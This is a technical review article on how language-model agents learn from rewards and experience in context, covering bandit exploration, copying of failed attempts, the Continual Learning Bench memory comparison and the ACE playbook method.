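| Banking77 | 17.2 | 10.4 | 64.8 | 66.0 | 84.6 |
| CLINC150 | 24.6 | 29.2 | 83.6 | 81.4 | 94.4 |
| NLU | 33.8 | 32.2 | 57.8 | 70.6 | 84.4 |
| TREC | 47.6 | 41.2 | 74.4 | 83.6 | 87.2 |
| TREC-fine | 23.8 | 29.0 | 61.0 | 74.0 | 76.0 |

The naive version barely learned, and on three of the tasks it ended below its starting point. Removing the failures made the method work. Qwen2.5 7B behaved similarly, rising from 6.2% to 72.2% on Banking77 with the random selection.

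Llama gets about one banking question in six right at first, mostly by matching the question to a plausible label. Those correct answers become examples that help it answer similar questions, which produces more correct examples. A label that the model never guesses stays out of the prompt, so the method needs some variety in the guesses. The second version got this variety from a high sampling temperature, which makes the model's choices more random. The third got it from the changing selection of examples, because a model's answers depend heavily on which examples it is given.

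The random selection mainly made learning steadier. With all successes in the prompt, accuracy sometimes dropped suddenly before recovering. Monea and colleagues measured steadiness by the rank correlation between accuracy and time, which is 1 if accuracy rises at every measurement. For Qwen2.5 7B on Banking77, it was 0.69 with all successes and 0.99 with the random selection. Llama still made slightly more mistakes over the 10,000 banking questions with the random selection (4,613 against 4,358). Building a new prompt for every input also takes a lot of computation, since the model can't reuse its work on earlier prompts. A variant that kept eight growing prompts and chose among them cut the tokens Llama processed on Banking77 by a factor of 190. Llama learned almost as well with this variant, but it failed with the smaller model Phi-3.5-mini.

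### Why the failures did harm

Failures were harmful in these experiments, even on TREC, where each one eliminates one of six labels. A failure carries less information than a success, since with 77 labels it still leaves 76 possibilities, but that would only make failures useless. To find out how Llama used them, the researchers varied the contents of its prompt. The table gives the final accuracy in per cent.

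| Contents of the prompt | Banking77, all episodes | Banking77, random tenth | CLINC150, all episodes | CLINC150, random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 64.8 | 66.0 | 83.6 | 81.4 |
| Successes and failures | 18.4 | 45.8 | 17.0 | 58.2 |
| Failures only | 6.0 | 21.4 | 8.2 | 20.8 |
| Both, with the verdicts swapped | 9.8 | 28.2 | 9.8 | 44.8 |
| Both, without any verdicts | 3.4 | 30.8 | 5.6 | 38.8 |

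Adding the failures lowered Llama's accuracy on the banking task by 20 points, and crowding out the successes does not fully explain the drop. Llama's context had room for more than 1,600 banking episodes, and a random tenth of 10,000 episodes is only about 1,000. The model did use the verdicts, since with the random selection, true verdicts raised accuracy by 15 to 19 points over no verdicts. Knowing that an answer was wrong helped, but not enough to offset the harm from seeing the wrong answer.

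Monea and colleagues describe the gains without rewards as negligible, which is true when every episode goes into the prompt. When episodes were selected at random, however, accuracy without rewards rose by about 14 points on both tasks. The labels have meaningful names, so a model can learn something from seeing questions paired with its own plausible guesses. A further experiment removed this help by replacing every name with an arbitrary one such as "label5". Llama then started at 2.0% on Banking77 and reached 45.4% with all successes in the prompt, but did not improve without rewards. This is the best evidence in the study that the reward drives the learning, because the model had no other way to learn which arbitrary label belonged to which kind of question.

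In the versions that worked, however, the harness did much of what a reinforcement learning algorithm normally does. It used the reward to discard the failures. The model then learned from a list of correct examples, as in few-shot prompting, except that it had to find those examples itself.

These are small models from 2024. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models did better. With random selection on Banking77, the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, reached 36.4%, and the largest, with 72 billion, reached 79.4%.

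### An unlucky first draw

In the classification tasks, a correct label always earned a reward. In many other tasks, a good choice can fail by chance, and an agent that trusts its early results may never learn that the choice was good.

Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons. Button A gives a reward 40% of the time and button B 60% of the time, but the agent doesn't know this. It tries each once, and only A gives a reward, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If the agent then always presses the button with the higher average reward, it will never press B again, because B's average is zero and A's will always be above zero. The agent gets about 20 fewer rewards per 100 presses than it would from B, and it never collects the evidence about B that would correct the mistake. To avoid this, it has to explore, which means sometimes pressing the button that looks worse.

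Problems of this kind are known as multi-armed bandits, after the slot machine. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a version with five buttons, one of which gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. With the plainest prompt, which listed the results of all earlier rounds, GPT-4 stopped pressing the best button early on in more than 60% of 20 runs of 500 rounds and never returned to it. In 50% of runs of 100 rounds, it never pressed the best button during the second half. A rule of always choosing the button with the best average failed in this way about as often (48%), while two standard bandit algorithms, which keep retrying little-tried options, did so at most 2% of the time.

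Only one of the many combinations of model and prompt explored well. It used GPT-4 with a hint to explore, an instruction to reason step by step, and a summary of each button's number of presses and average payout. In 3% of its 40 runs of 200 rounds, it never pressed the best button in the second half, compared with 12% when the prompt gave the raw list of results instead of the summary. The raw list still led to a higher median payout. Exploring lowers payouts at first, and a median can hide a minority of very poor runs, so the advantage of exploring would show only over longer runs.

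Keeping only the successes, the remedy used in the classification tasks, would hide how often each option fails. Suppose the agent has pressed A 50 times and won 20 times, and pressed B 5 times and won 3 times. A prompt with only the successes shows 20 wins for A and 3 for B, which makes A look far better even though B has won 60% of the time and A only 40%. When outcomes depend partly on chance, the agent needs the failures to work out how often each option succeeds. A summary with counts and averages preserves that information without showing the model a long list of failed attempts.

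Models newer than GPT-4 have shown the same weakness. In *Failing to Explore* (January 2026), JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues tested then state-of-the-art models on three interactive tasks with a limited number of steps. The models explored too little, and often did significantly worse than simple rules that first explore and then exploit what they have found. Periodically summarising the history improved their exploration, consistent with the earlier GPT-4 result. According to *Semantic Bandits* (2026), the names of the options can also interfere, because a model's prior associations with them bias how it balances exploring and exploiting.

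### Models trained to learn in context

The term "in-context reinforcement learning" originally referred to a network that learns during training how to improve from experience in its context, unlike the models described so far, which received ordinary training and then a prompt. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) introduced a well-known method for this. The method runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks and records its whole learning history on each, from the clumsy early episodes to the skilled late ones. It then trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next action from the history so far.

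Because the recorded agent improves over the course of the history, the network can predict the agent's actions accurately only by choosing actions slightly better than those it has just seen. When the researchers then froze the weights and gave the network a new task, it kept choosing slightly better actions than those in its own history, and so improved from episode to episode. It also learned from fewer attempts than the algorithm that produced the training data.

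The network's training data consisted of records of agents improving at tasks over many episodes. Ordinary text contains few such records, so this success does not show that an ordinary language model can do the same from a prompt.

Training a language model directly on bandit problems is an intermediate approach. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), language models trained this way lost fewer payouts overall than before training, but they became more likely to abandon the best option for good. The training rewarded them for doing well in the rounds they played, and quickly settling on a decent option is often enough for that.

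### Repeated attempts at one task

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion than Krishnamurthy and colleagues. In their method, the model attempts the same task repeatedly, with all its earlier attempts and their numerical scores in the prompt. The model is instructed alternately to try something different from every earlier attempt and to build the best answer it can from the high-scoring ones. The first instruction supplies the exploration that models tend to neglect.

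Their most striking result comes from the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. For example, 4, 7, 8 and 8 give (7 − 8/8) × 4. GPT-4.1 had 50 attempts at each of 100 problems and scored its own steps from 0 to 3. It solved 90% of the problems at least once, compared with 49% for 50 independent attempts and 44% for Reflexion. Because the independent attempts also had 50 tries per problem, luck over repeated tries can't explain the gain. But the 90% figure doesn't mean that the model could tell which of its 50 answers was right.

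Some of the gain must come from the instruction to try something different, because independent attempts often repeat each other. But when Song and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 only that instruction, without scores, the results were clearly worse. Setting all the scores to zero also lowered performance. Both comparisons suggest that the model used the scores.

The advantage was less consistent on other tasks. Song and colleagues' figures include several ties and two losses, although they write that in all settings their method outperformed Reflexion and Self-Refine, a method in which the model criticises and revises its own answer. When Qwen3-32B reasoned at length before answering, it solved 83.3% of problems from the AIME mathematics competition with Self-Refine and 80.0% with the scored attempts. Self-Refine was also slightly ahead in creative writing with Phi-4.

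In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) question whether the scores matter at all. They had Qwen-3.5-9B make repeated attempts at programming problems and at ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments that Song and colleagues had also used. They gave the model true scores, reversed scores (with the best attempts labelled as the worst), random scores or no scores. In all four conditions, the model improved well beyond independent attempts, and the differences between conditions were small. On the programming problems, it did slightly worse with reversed scores than with true ones.

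Six models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, received a fixed set of five earlier attempts at each programming problem. In 213 of the 360 combinations of model and problem, seeing the attempts with their true scores did not improve on independent attempts. In 133, it helped, but random or reversed scores did at least as well. In the remaining 14 (3.9%), true scores helped more than both random and reversed scores.

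That last figure probably exaggerates how little the scores matter. If all three kinds of score worked equally well and never tied, true scores would do best in about a third of the 147 improved cases, or 49, by chance. The much lower number suggests many ties, perhaps on problems where every version earned full marks and the scores could not make a difference.

### Copying the failed attempt

Kwon and colleagues also measured directly whether a low score discourages the model from repeating an attempt. They put ten earlier programs into the prompt and had Qwen-3.5-9B write 500 new ones. The share of answers matching one of the ten was 16.3% without the earlier programs in the prompt and 34.3% with them but without their scores. The model became more likely to repeat even the worst program, whose share rose from 0.7% to 3.1%. Showing that program's low score reduced its share only to 2.5%.

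Labelling all ten programs as failures reduced the overall rate of repetition to about 27%, and it stayed near 30% with an instruction not to imitate the repeated failures. A program's position in the prompt mattered more than its score. Moving the best program to the end raised its share from 3.0% to 13.2%.

Kwon and colleagues conclude that the model mostly imitates the examples in its context and makes little use of the rewards. This fits the results on the classification tasks, where the model improved once the harness had removed the bad examples. It fits less well with the results for GPT-4.1, which did worse without scores. The models and instructions differed, and Kwon and colleagues tested no model known to have more than 100 billion parameters, so larger models may make more use of rewards.

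Very small models show the copying most clearly. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, which had just made a faulty tool call and received an error message. He compared the probability of the same call, a, before and after the failure entered the context C, and split the change into two parts with the help of a neutral reply that did not reveal whether the call had worked:

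$$\log\frac{\pi(a \mid C, a, \text{error})}{\pi(a \mid C)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi(a \mid C, a, \text{neutral})}{\pi(a \mid C)}}_{\text{effect of seeing the call}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi(a \mid C, a, \text{error})}{\pi(a \mid C, a, \text{neutral})}}_{\text{effect of the error message}}$$

If a model learns from the error, the left side should be negative, but it was positive for all six models. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54, and the call's presence alone accounted for 83% of the effect. The larger model in each family copied less, but Gumaan warns against extrapolating this trend to large models.

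Deleting the failed call did not solve the problem either, because a model that always picks its most probable output repeats its mistake when given the same context. Replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong worked better, removing 76% of the unwanted effect. Kwon and colleagues found something similar with Qwen-3.5-9B. When written reflections replaced the earlier programs, only about 12% of the model's answers matched one of those programs, fewer than when it had no memory at all.

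## Continual Learning Bench: full history against notes and memory systems

Most of the models that copied their own failed attempts were small, and most of the tasks called for a single answer or a short program. For larger models doing longer work, keeping everything in the context is hard to beat. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with written notes and dedicated memory systems in six kinds of work. An agent that kept its full history scored highest, but its lead over the best alternatives could be due to chance.

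### Six sequences of related episodes

Asawa and colleagues built six sequences whose episodes share a hidden structure, which the agent has to discover as it works. In an ordinary benchmark, the problems are unrelated, so solving one does little to help with the next.

| Sequence | Episodes | The agent's work | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind Spectrum Monitoring | 90 | Report which parts of a radio band are in use | Transmitters that are silent now but appeared in earlier scans |
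| Codebase Adaptation | 19 | Fix bugs in two Python projects | Where the relevant code is and how to run the tests |
| Cohort Studies | 20 | Estimate survival rates for a fictional disease | How risk factors combine across five studies |
| Database Exploration | 40 | Answer questions about product reviews | Table names, units and other conventions |
| Exploitable Poker | 120 | Play against opponents with fixed strategies | Each opponent's habits |
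| Sales Prediction | 12 | Forecast demand for furniture | Growth rates and the effect of prices |

Each sequence had to leave room for improvement, have a structure that models did not already know from training, and provide information in early episodes that was useful in later ones. Two of the researchers checked every sequence. Two or three experts in the field then judged whether the work was realistic, whether early knowledge would help later, and whether the improvement would be large enough to measure.

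The experts reviewed specifications, so their review doesn't establish how much a person would improve in practice. According to Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, work on measuring human performance is still under way for some tasks.

Conditions change partway through a sequence. In poker, one type of opponent replaces another, and an earlier type may return later. In spectrum monitoring, the full set of transmitters stays the same, but more of them become active. In Database Exploration, the data changes.

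### Forty questions about a changing database

In Database Exploration, the agent answers questions about Amazon reviews of office products, electronics and musical instruments, without a description of how the database is organised. For each question, it may run up to 15 exploratory queries before answering. If q is the number of queries it uses, its reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - q/15 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

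One question is how many verified purchases the electronics data contains. An agent that knows from earlier questions that these reviews are in the table g2_reviews, and that the column vrf marks verified purchases, can count them with one query and earn 0.93. Without that knowledge, it needs two or three queries, and three would still earn 0.80. Not knowing other conventions can lead to a wrong answer and lose the agent the whole reward. For example, electronics prices are in cents, while prices in the other two groups are in dollars.

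After question 20, the database is migrated. Electronics products get a new column with updated prices, but the old price column remains. The attributes table for musical instruments loses some rows and is renamed with the ending "legacy", and another table replaces it. In a talk published as Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Asawa explained that the agent is told about the migration and is told when an answer is wrong.

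An agent can act on outdated knowledge without getting an error message. If it remembers the old price column, its query still runs and returns a plausible but outdated figure. The agent has to work out from the feedback which parts of its knowledge are no longer correct, and keep the rest.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did best on this sequence. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, it averaged 0.55 per question with its experience and 0.21 without it. Sonnet averaged 0.38 with plain full history and 0.16 without it. Asawa and colleagues observed that the stateless version often scored zero, while the version with history rarely did. Much of the benefit therefore came from avoiding failed questions rather than from saving a query or two.

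### Gain as a share of the possible improvement

A high reward may only mean that the model was good at the work from the start. Without any memory, Sonnet won about 317 big blinds over the 120 poker hands, while GPT-5.4 won 134. (A big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets.) The benchmark therefore subtracts the stateless baseline from the reward and divides by the room left for improvement:

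$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{stateful}} - \bar r_{\text{stateless}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{stateless}}}$$

If the maximum score is 1.0 and an agent averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, its normalised gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. An improvement from 0.70 to 0.85 would be a gain of 50%, because it closes half the remaining gap. The measure comes from education research, where researchers used it to compare ways of teaching physics.

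The maximum is sometimes unattainable. To reach it, an agent would have to answer all 40 questions in Database Exploration correctly without a single query, or fix every bug in Codebase Adaptation in one step. A gain of 25% therefore doesn't mean that the agent learned only a quarter of what it could have. The maximum for poker is more realistic, since it comes from simulating an expert who knows each opponent's strategy but not the hidden cards.

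A system can also show a large gain because its baseline is poor. In Cohort Studies, Sonnet with a notepad had the largest gain of any system but the lowest reward, because it had done even worse without its notes. Asawa and colleagues therefore also report a normalised reward, which measures every system against the same baseline, GPT-5.4's stateless score.

### The systems and their scores

The full-history system keeps the whole conversation in the context and cuts it only when it no longer fits. In the notepad system, the model keeps structured notes instead, and the harness inserts them at the start of each step. Mem0, a memory system, automatically extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step. ACE updates a playbook of lessons after every episode.

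The coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each worked through a sequence as one continuous conversation, which they shortened automatically as it grew. This makes them closer to full history than to the notepad.

The table gives normalised reward and gain as percentages, averaged over the six sequences, with 95% intervals. The cost covers one complete run through all six. Asawa and colleagues ran each system five times, except Codex, for which they give no intervals.

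| System | Model | Reward | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 ± 4.1 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 ± 7.1 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1 ± 6.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2 ± 4.4 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | $49.6 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0 ± 3.3 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | $14.3 |
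| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0 ± 4.7 | 16.4 ± 3.8 | $7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 6.6 | 14.6 | $27.2 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6 ± 2.7 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 ± 5.7 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2 ± 3.4 | 9.4 ± 3.0 | $13.3 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6 ± 4.1 | 6.2 ± 3.8 | $15.2 |

### How far ahead plain history is

Full history clearly beat only the notepad, with both Sonnet and GPT-5.4, and ACE, which cost more than three times as much. These results support a weaker claim than Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that full history outperforms dedicated memory systems. With Sonnet, full history gained only 1.5 points more than Claude Code, well within the intervals. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 and full history had practically the same gain and cost. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad was slightly ahead of full history.

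The intervals are also too narrow for comparing gains, because the researchers ran each stateless baseline only once and left out its random variation. On Codebase Adaptation, GPT-5.4's stateless score ranged from 8.1 to 10.0 out of 19 across the different memory systems. Different prompts may explain some of this spread, but it is large compared with the effect of turning memory on, which ranged from a loss of 0.8 to a gain of 3.0.

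Snorkel AI's leaderboard gives slightly different averages from the paper for the same systems. Sonnet gains 24.1% whether it uses full history or Claude Code, while GPT-5.4 gains 22.4% with Mem0 and 18.9% with full history. The leaderboard's results for spectrum monitoring match the paper's, so the averages may differ because the leaderboard combines the sequences differently.

The gains also differ widely between sequences, which the average does not show. The normalised gains below are percentages calculated from the rewards Asawa and colleagues published for each sequence.

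| Sequence | Sonnet, full history | Sonnet, Claude Code | Sonnet, notepad | GPT-5.4, full history | GPT-5.4, Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum | 24 | 35 | 23 | 38 | 20 |
| Codebase | 23 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 27 |
| Cohort Studies | 7 | −13 | 16 | −2 | −3 |
| Database | 25 | 44 | 11 | 24 | 36 |
| Poker | 3 | 7 | −25 | −4 | −2 |
| Sales | 71 | 65 | 75 | 57 | 42 |

Sales Prediction contributes almost half of the average gain of the best system, Sonnet with full history. Without it, that average would fall from 25.4% to about 16%. In that sequence, the agent's working folder also persists between episodes, so every system can save old sales data, programs and fitted statistical models there. The largest gains may therefore come as much from these files as from how the system manages its context.

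On Database Exploration, Claude Code and Mem0 did much better than full history with the same models. Mem0 did worse on spectrum monitoring, perhaps because it retrieves only ten items at a time and the agent eventually has to track 13 channels. In poker, experience lowered the winnings of five of the 12 systems. The winnings of Sonnet with the notepad fell from 317 big blinds to 115. Poker results vary a lot by chance, but this drop is several times the standard error between runs.

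In the Snorkel AI talk, Asawa tentatively offered two reasons why agents that edit their own memory don't do better. The extra processing can fill the context with irrelevant material, and a model may be too confident in what it has already written to revise it. He called the design of better harnesses an open question.

The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of memory. With full history, gains ranged from 6.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.4% for Sonnet. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gained less than the smaller model from the same company. Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4% at a quarter of Sonnet's cost.

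Full history gave good results even though it keeps failures in the prompt, perhaps because a failed database question still leaves behind table names, sample rows and query results. In the classification experiments of Monea and colleagues, a failure left only a wrong label, and small models barely learned until the harness removed their failures from the prompt.

### Stability and plasticity

When conditions change, an agent has to retain what is still true (stability) while learning what is new (plasticity). Asawa and colleagues split each system's gain into these two parts. They call a stretch of episodes under the same conditions a variant. In the first episode of a variant, the agent can use only what it learned earlier, but by later episodes it has some experience of the new conditions.

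Let B be the set of first episodes and W the remaining ones, and let f be the share of all episodes that each set contains. Then

$$\hat g_{\text{stability}} = f_B\,\frac{\bar r_{B,\text{stateful}} - \bar r_{B,\text{stateless}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{stateless}}}, \qquad \hat g_{\text{plasticity}} = f_W\,\frac{\bar r_{W,\text{stateful}} - \bar r_{W,\text{stateless}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{stateless}}}$$

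and the two add up to the normalised gain.

Suppose a sequence has 12 episodes in three variants, and the stateless agent always scores 0.40. With experience, the agent still scores 0.40 on the first episode of each variant but scores 0.60 on the other nine episodes. Its average is 0.55 and its gain is 25%, as in the earlier example. The entire gain counts as plasticity, since 0.75 × 0.20/0.60 = 0.25.

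Sonnet with a notepad was the most stable system but adapted less well to new information. Full history and Claude Code showed the most plasticity. ACE and GPT-5.4 with full history had almost no stability, so their gains came from repeated exposure to the same conditions, and they lost information when the conditions changed.

The formula favours plasticity, however, because most episodes are not the first in a variant. Poker has 120 hands but only five stages, and the agent has no experience on the first hand of the first stage. The plasticity term also includes some retained knowledge. If an agent answers question 30 about the database with a still-valid fact it learned before the migration, the benefit counts as plasticity.

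### Early beliefs and later evidence

Asawa and colleagues write that agents commonly struggle to give up early, incorrect beliefs, even when they learn that their answers are wrong. This is plausible, since *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how an old summary can override newer evidence when the memory system retrieves it more readily and nothing marks it as expired. But Asawa and colleagues don't report how often this happened, and neither of the two failures they describe in detail is of this kind.

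In one example from Sales Prediction, the agent changed its mind too easily. After a round that scored 0.945, it decided it had overestimated sales of a king-size bed frame in New York and forecast flat sales of about 230 a year for the next five years. The next round scored 0.936. The agent then decided it had underestimated the same product and forecast a rise from 321 to 580, or about 16% a year. The score is a single number covering 75 forecasts, so a drop of 0.009 gave little reason for such a reversal. The agent gave the latest score more weight than everything it had seen of long-run demand in New York.

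The other example comes from Cohort Studies, where the agent estimates survival for 36 groups of patients after each study. In the fifteenth episode, the data lacked the variables that define 28 of the groups. The agent had seen such variables in earlier studies, including family history and a protein measurement, and its notes contained relevant evidence. But it decided that the groups belonged to a different study and gave all 28 the same three survival rates. Its reward was 0.005, about what it would have received for reporting the study's average for everyone.

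This agent held a false belief, but it had no feedback to ignore, because agents in Cohort Studies never see a score between episodes. Asawa and colleagues call this a failure of plasticity. It fits their description of a stability failure at least as well, since the agent didn't reuse what it had already learned.

### Longer sequences and newer models

The sequences have 12 to 120 episodes, far fewer than an agent might go through in long-term use. Asawa said in his talk that full history may do worse over hundreds or thousands of episodes, when the record no longer fits in the context, and he plans longer sequences. He expects systems that update their weights to do better in the long run, but the benchmark does not yet include any.

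The models are also no longer the strongest available. Snorkel AI's leaderboard still lists only the original 12 systems, and the newest model among them is Opus 4.7. *Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, tested newer models with frozen weights, but it addresses a different question.

The Exam has 120 tasks from professional work, each with five levels, and an agent must pass one level before attempting the next. In one task, an engineering team uses an old version of a processor design. The agent first lists the later bug fixes that affect the team's chips. At the following levels, it uses this list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks its security and documents the faults for customers. The agent keeps its memory throughout all 120 tasks.

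In one run, the agent could submit its work only once per level. In a separate run, it could revise a failed submission after learning which broad category of requirements it had missed. The table shows the share of the 600 levels that four of the 17 systems passed:

| System | One submission | Feedback and a revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 42.2% | 47.7% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 27.0% | 40.2% |
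| Codex, GPT-5.6-Sol | 27.8% | 33.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.8% | 33.2% |

Sixteen systems did better with feedback, and the median improvement was 5.3 percentage points. These figures measure the combined benefit of feedback and a second try, whereas the gain in Continual Learning Bench measures the benefit of earlier episodes. A successful revision can also raise the score more than once, because it unlocks later levels that would otherwise count as failures.

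When it had one submission per level, Opus 5 passed the first level in 79% of tasks but all five in only 20%. Passing five levels in a row is harder than passing one, so this decline doesn't necessarily mean it learned poorly. It passed the second level in 62% of the tasks in which it had passed the first, and the fifth level in 80% of the tasks in which it reached the fifth. Some tasks may have been easier at every level, so the higher pass rate at the fifth level doesn't prove learning either.

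The Exam offers clearer evidence that the harness matters. Six models ran in both Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, two general-purpose agent harnesses, and every one passed more levels in Hermes-Agent. With feedback, the average was 28.2% in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. But the harnesses may also differ in how well they use tools or plan, so memory may not be the cause.

The Exam has no stateless baseline, as its creators acknowledge. Resetting the harness before each task would show how much an agent benefits from earlier tasks, but not how much it benefits from earlier levels of the same task. The Exam can also start an agent at a later level with prepared files from the previous ones, so this second benefit could be tested too.

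## ACE: a playbook of lessons built from experience

In Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), an agent collects lessons from many tasks in one long document, called the playbook, and reads it before each new task. A Reflexion agent uses its reflections only when it retries the task they came from, whereas an ACE agent should be able to use its lessons on tasks it has never seen. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) designed the method, described in *Agentic Context Engineering*, to fix memory systems that lose lessons when they rewrite them. In Continual Learning Bench, ACE gained less than an agent that simply kept its full history, but both ACE's designers and a rival team measured large gains with it on AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated everyday apps.

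### From code skills to written lessons

ACE belongs to a line of systems that store reusable experience outside a frozen model:

| System | What it stores |
|---|---|
| Voyager (2023) | Skills as executable code, for an agent in a simulated world |
| ExpeL (2023) | Lessons from a set of training tasks, plus past trajectories |
| Agent Workflow Memory (2024) | Routines taken from successful trajectories, for example in web navigation |
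| Dynamic Cheatsheet (2025) | Strategies and code snippets, in one document that the model keeps rewriting |
| ReasoningBank (2025) | General strategies from both successes and failures |
| ACE (2025) | Separate lessons, each with a record of how often it helped or harmed |

Voyager's skills are code, which an agent can run without interpreting it, but only where the commands it uses exist. A written lesson can apply more widely, though the model has to work out when and how to use it.

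The systems also differ in how they deal with bad lessons. In ExpeL, according to Jayaram and colleagues, the model can edit a lesson or vote it up or down, and a lesson is deleted when its vote count reaches zero. ReasoningBank uses a language model to judge whether an attempt succeeded, so a wrong judgment can add a bad lesson to the store.

Dynamic Cheatsheet, ACE's direct predecessor, has the model rewrite its entire memory document after each task. When Zhang and colleagues ran it on AppWorld, the document had grown to 18,282 tokens (the word fragments that models process) after 60 steps, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the document to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent reached with no memory. They call this context collapse. This is a single example chosen as an illustration, but any system in which a model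 rewrites its entire memory runs the same risk.

### How an entry enters the playbook

ACE divides the work among three roles. The Generator attempts the task with the playbook in its context and marks which entries were useful or misleading. The Reflector reads the trajectory and the feedback and works out what went wrong and what to do instead. The Curator compares this diagnosis with the playbook and writes only the missing lessons. In the main experiments, DeepSeek-V3.1 played all three roles under different instructions.

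An ordinary program, not a language model, then inserts the new lessons. If P is the playbook, τ the trajectory and f the feedback, the two ways of updating are

$$P_{t+1} = \mathrm{Rewrite}(P_t, \tau_t, f_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P_{t+1} = \mathrm{Apply}(P_t, \Delta_t)$$

where Δ is the small set of edits from the Curator. With the formula on the left, every old lesson has to survive another pass through the model. With the one on the right, which ACE uses, an old lesson stays as it is unless an edit concerns it.

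The instructions for the Reflector and Curator contain a worked example. An agent has to find out how much money its user has sent to roommates since the start of the year. It searches the payment descriptions for words such as "rent" and "utilities" and arrives at 79, but the correct total is 1,068. The Reflector concludes that the agent should have looked up the roommates in the Phone app, which records how each contact is related to the user. The Curator adds a lesson, and the program gives it an identifier and two counters. The entry might then look like this:

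> **ctx-00263** (helpful 0, harmful 0): To find out who is a roommate or other contact, use the Phone app. Never infer relationships from payment descriptions.

If the Generator uses the entry in a later task, the Reflector marks it as helpful, harmful or neutral, and the program updates the counters. A clean-up step merges entries with nearly the same meaning and can remove those with a record of harm.

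Changing an entry's content is harder. The published instructions let the Curator add entries but not rewrite them, so a correction is added beside the lesson it corrects. Jayaram and colleagues manually changed the stopping condition in the rule about API pages from the address book example, and the agent then solved the task that the old wording had made it fail. Its success rate on the hardest AppWorld tasks rose from 66.7% to 73.0%, but that is a difference of only about four tasks and could be noise.

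A person made that correction. The IBM system counts how many episodes led to the same lesson, and this count was high for the faulty rule. ACE's harmful counter could in principle expose such a rule, if the Reflector traces the failure back to it.

### Results with and without reference answers

Zhang and colleagues built playbooks in two ways. In offline adaptation, the agent goes through the training tasks up to five times, then attempts the test tasks with a fixed playbook. In online adaptation, it works through the test tasks in order and updates the playbook after each one, so it answers each task before learning from it. The table gives the percentage of AppWorld tasks that DeepSeek-V3.1 solved.

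| Playbook | Ordinary tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 41.5 |
| Offline, with reference solutions | 76.2 | 57.3 |
| Offline, without them | 75.0 | 54.4 |
| Online, without them | 69.6 | 66.0 |

The reference solutions made little difference here because AppWorld provides other feedback. The agent can see whether its code runs and what the apps return. Online adaptation worked best on the harder tasks, perhaps because the agent could learn from those tasks as it went.

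However, the online agent began the test with a playbook built offline. Without that playbook, it solved 67.9% of the ordinary tasks and 61.4% of the harder ones. The paper describes no such preparation for Dynamic Cheatsheet, which solved 65.5% and 52.3%. ACE's advantage is therefore smaller than in the headline comparison, but it is still about nine percentage points on the harder tasks.

The model gets less feedback on two financial benchmarks. In FiNER, it gives items in company reports one of 139 labels each. In Formula, it applies financial concepts and calculates an answer.

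| Playbook | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| Offline, with correct answers | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| Offline, without them | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| Online, with correct answers | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| Online, without them | 67.3 | 78.5 |

Without correct answers, the gain on FiNER nearly vanished offline and became a loss online. A wrong label can look as plausible as a right one, so the Reflector may have drawn lessons from wrong labels it treated as correct. On Formula, the agent improved greatly even without the answers, perhaps because a model can recheck a calculation. The loss on FiNER occurred only with DeepSeek-V3.1. Under the same conditions, GPT-5.1 gained 1.7 points and gpt-oss-120b gained 3.9.

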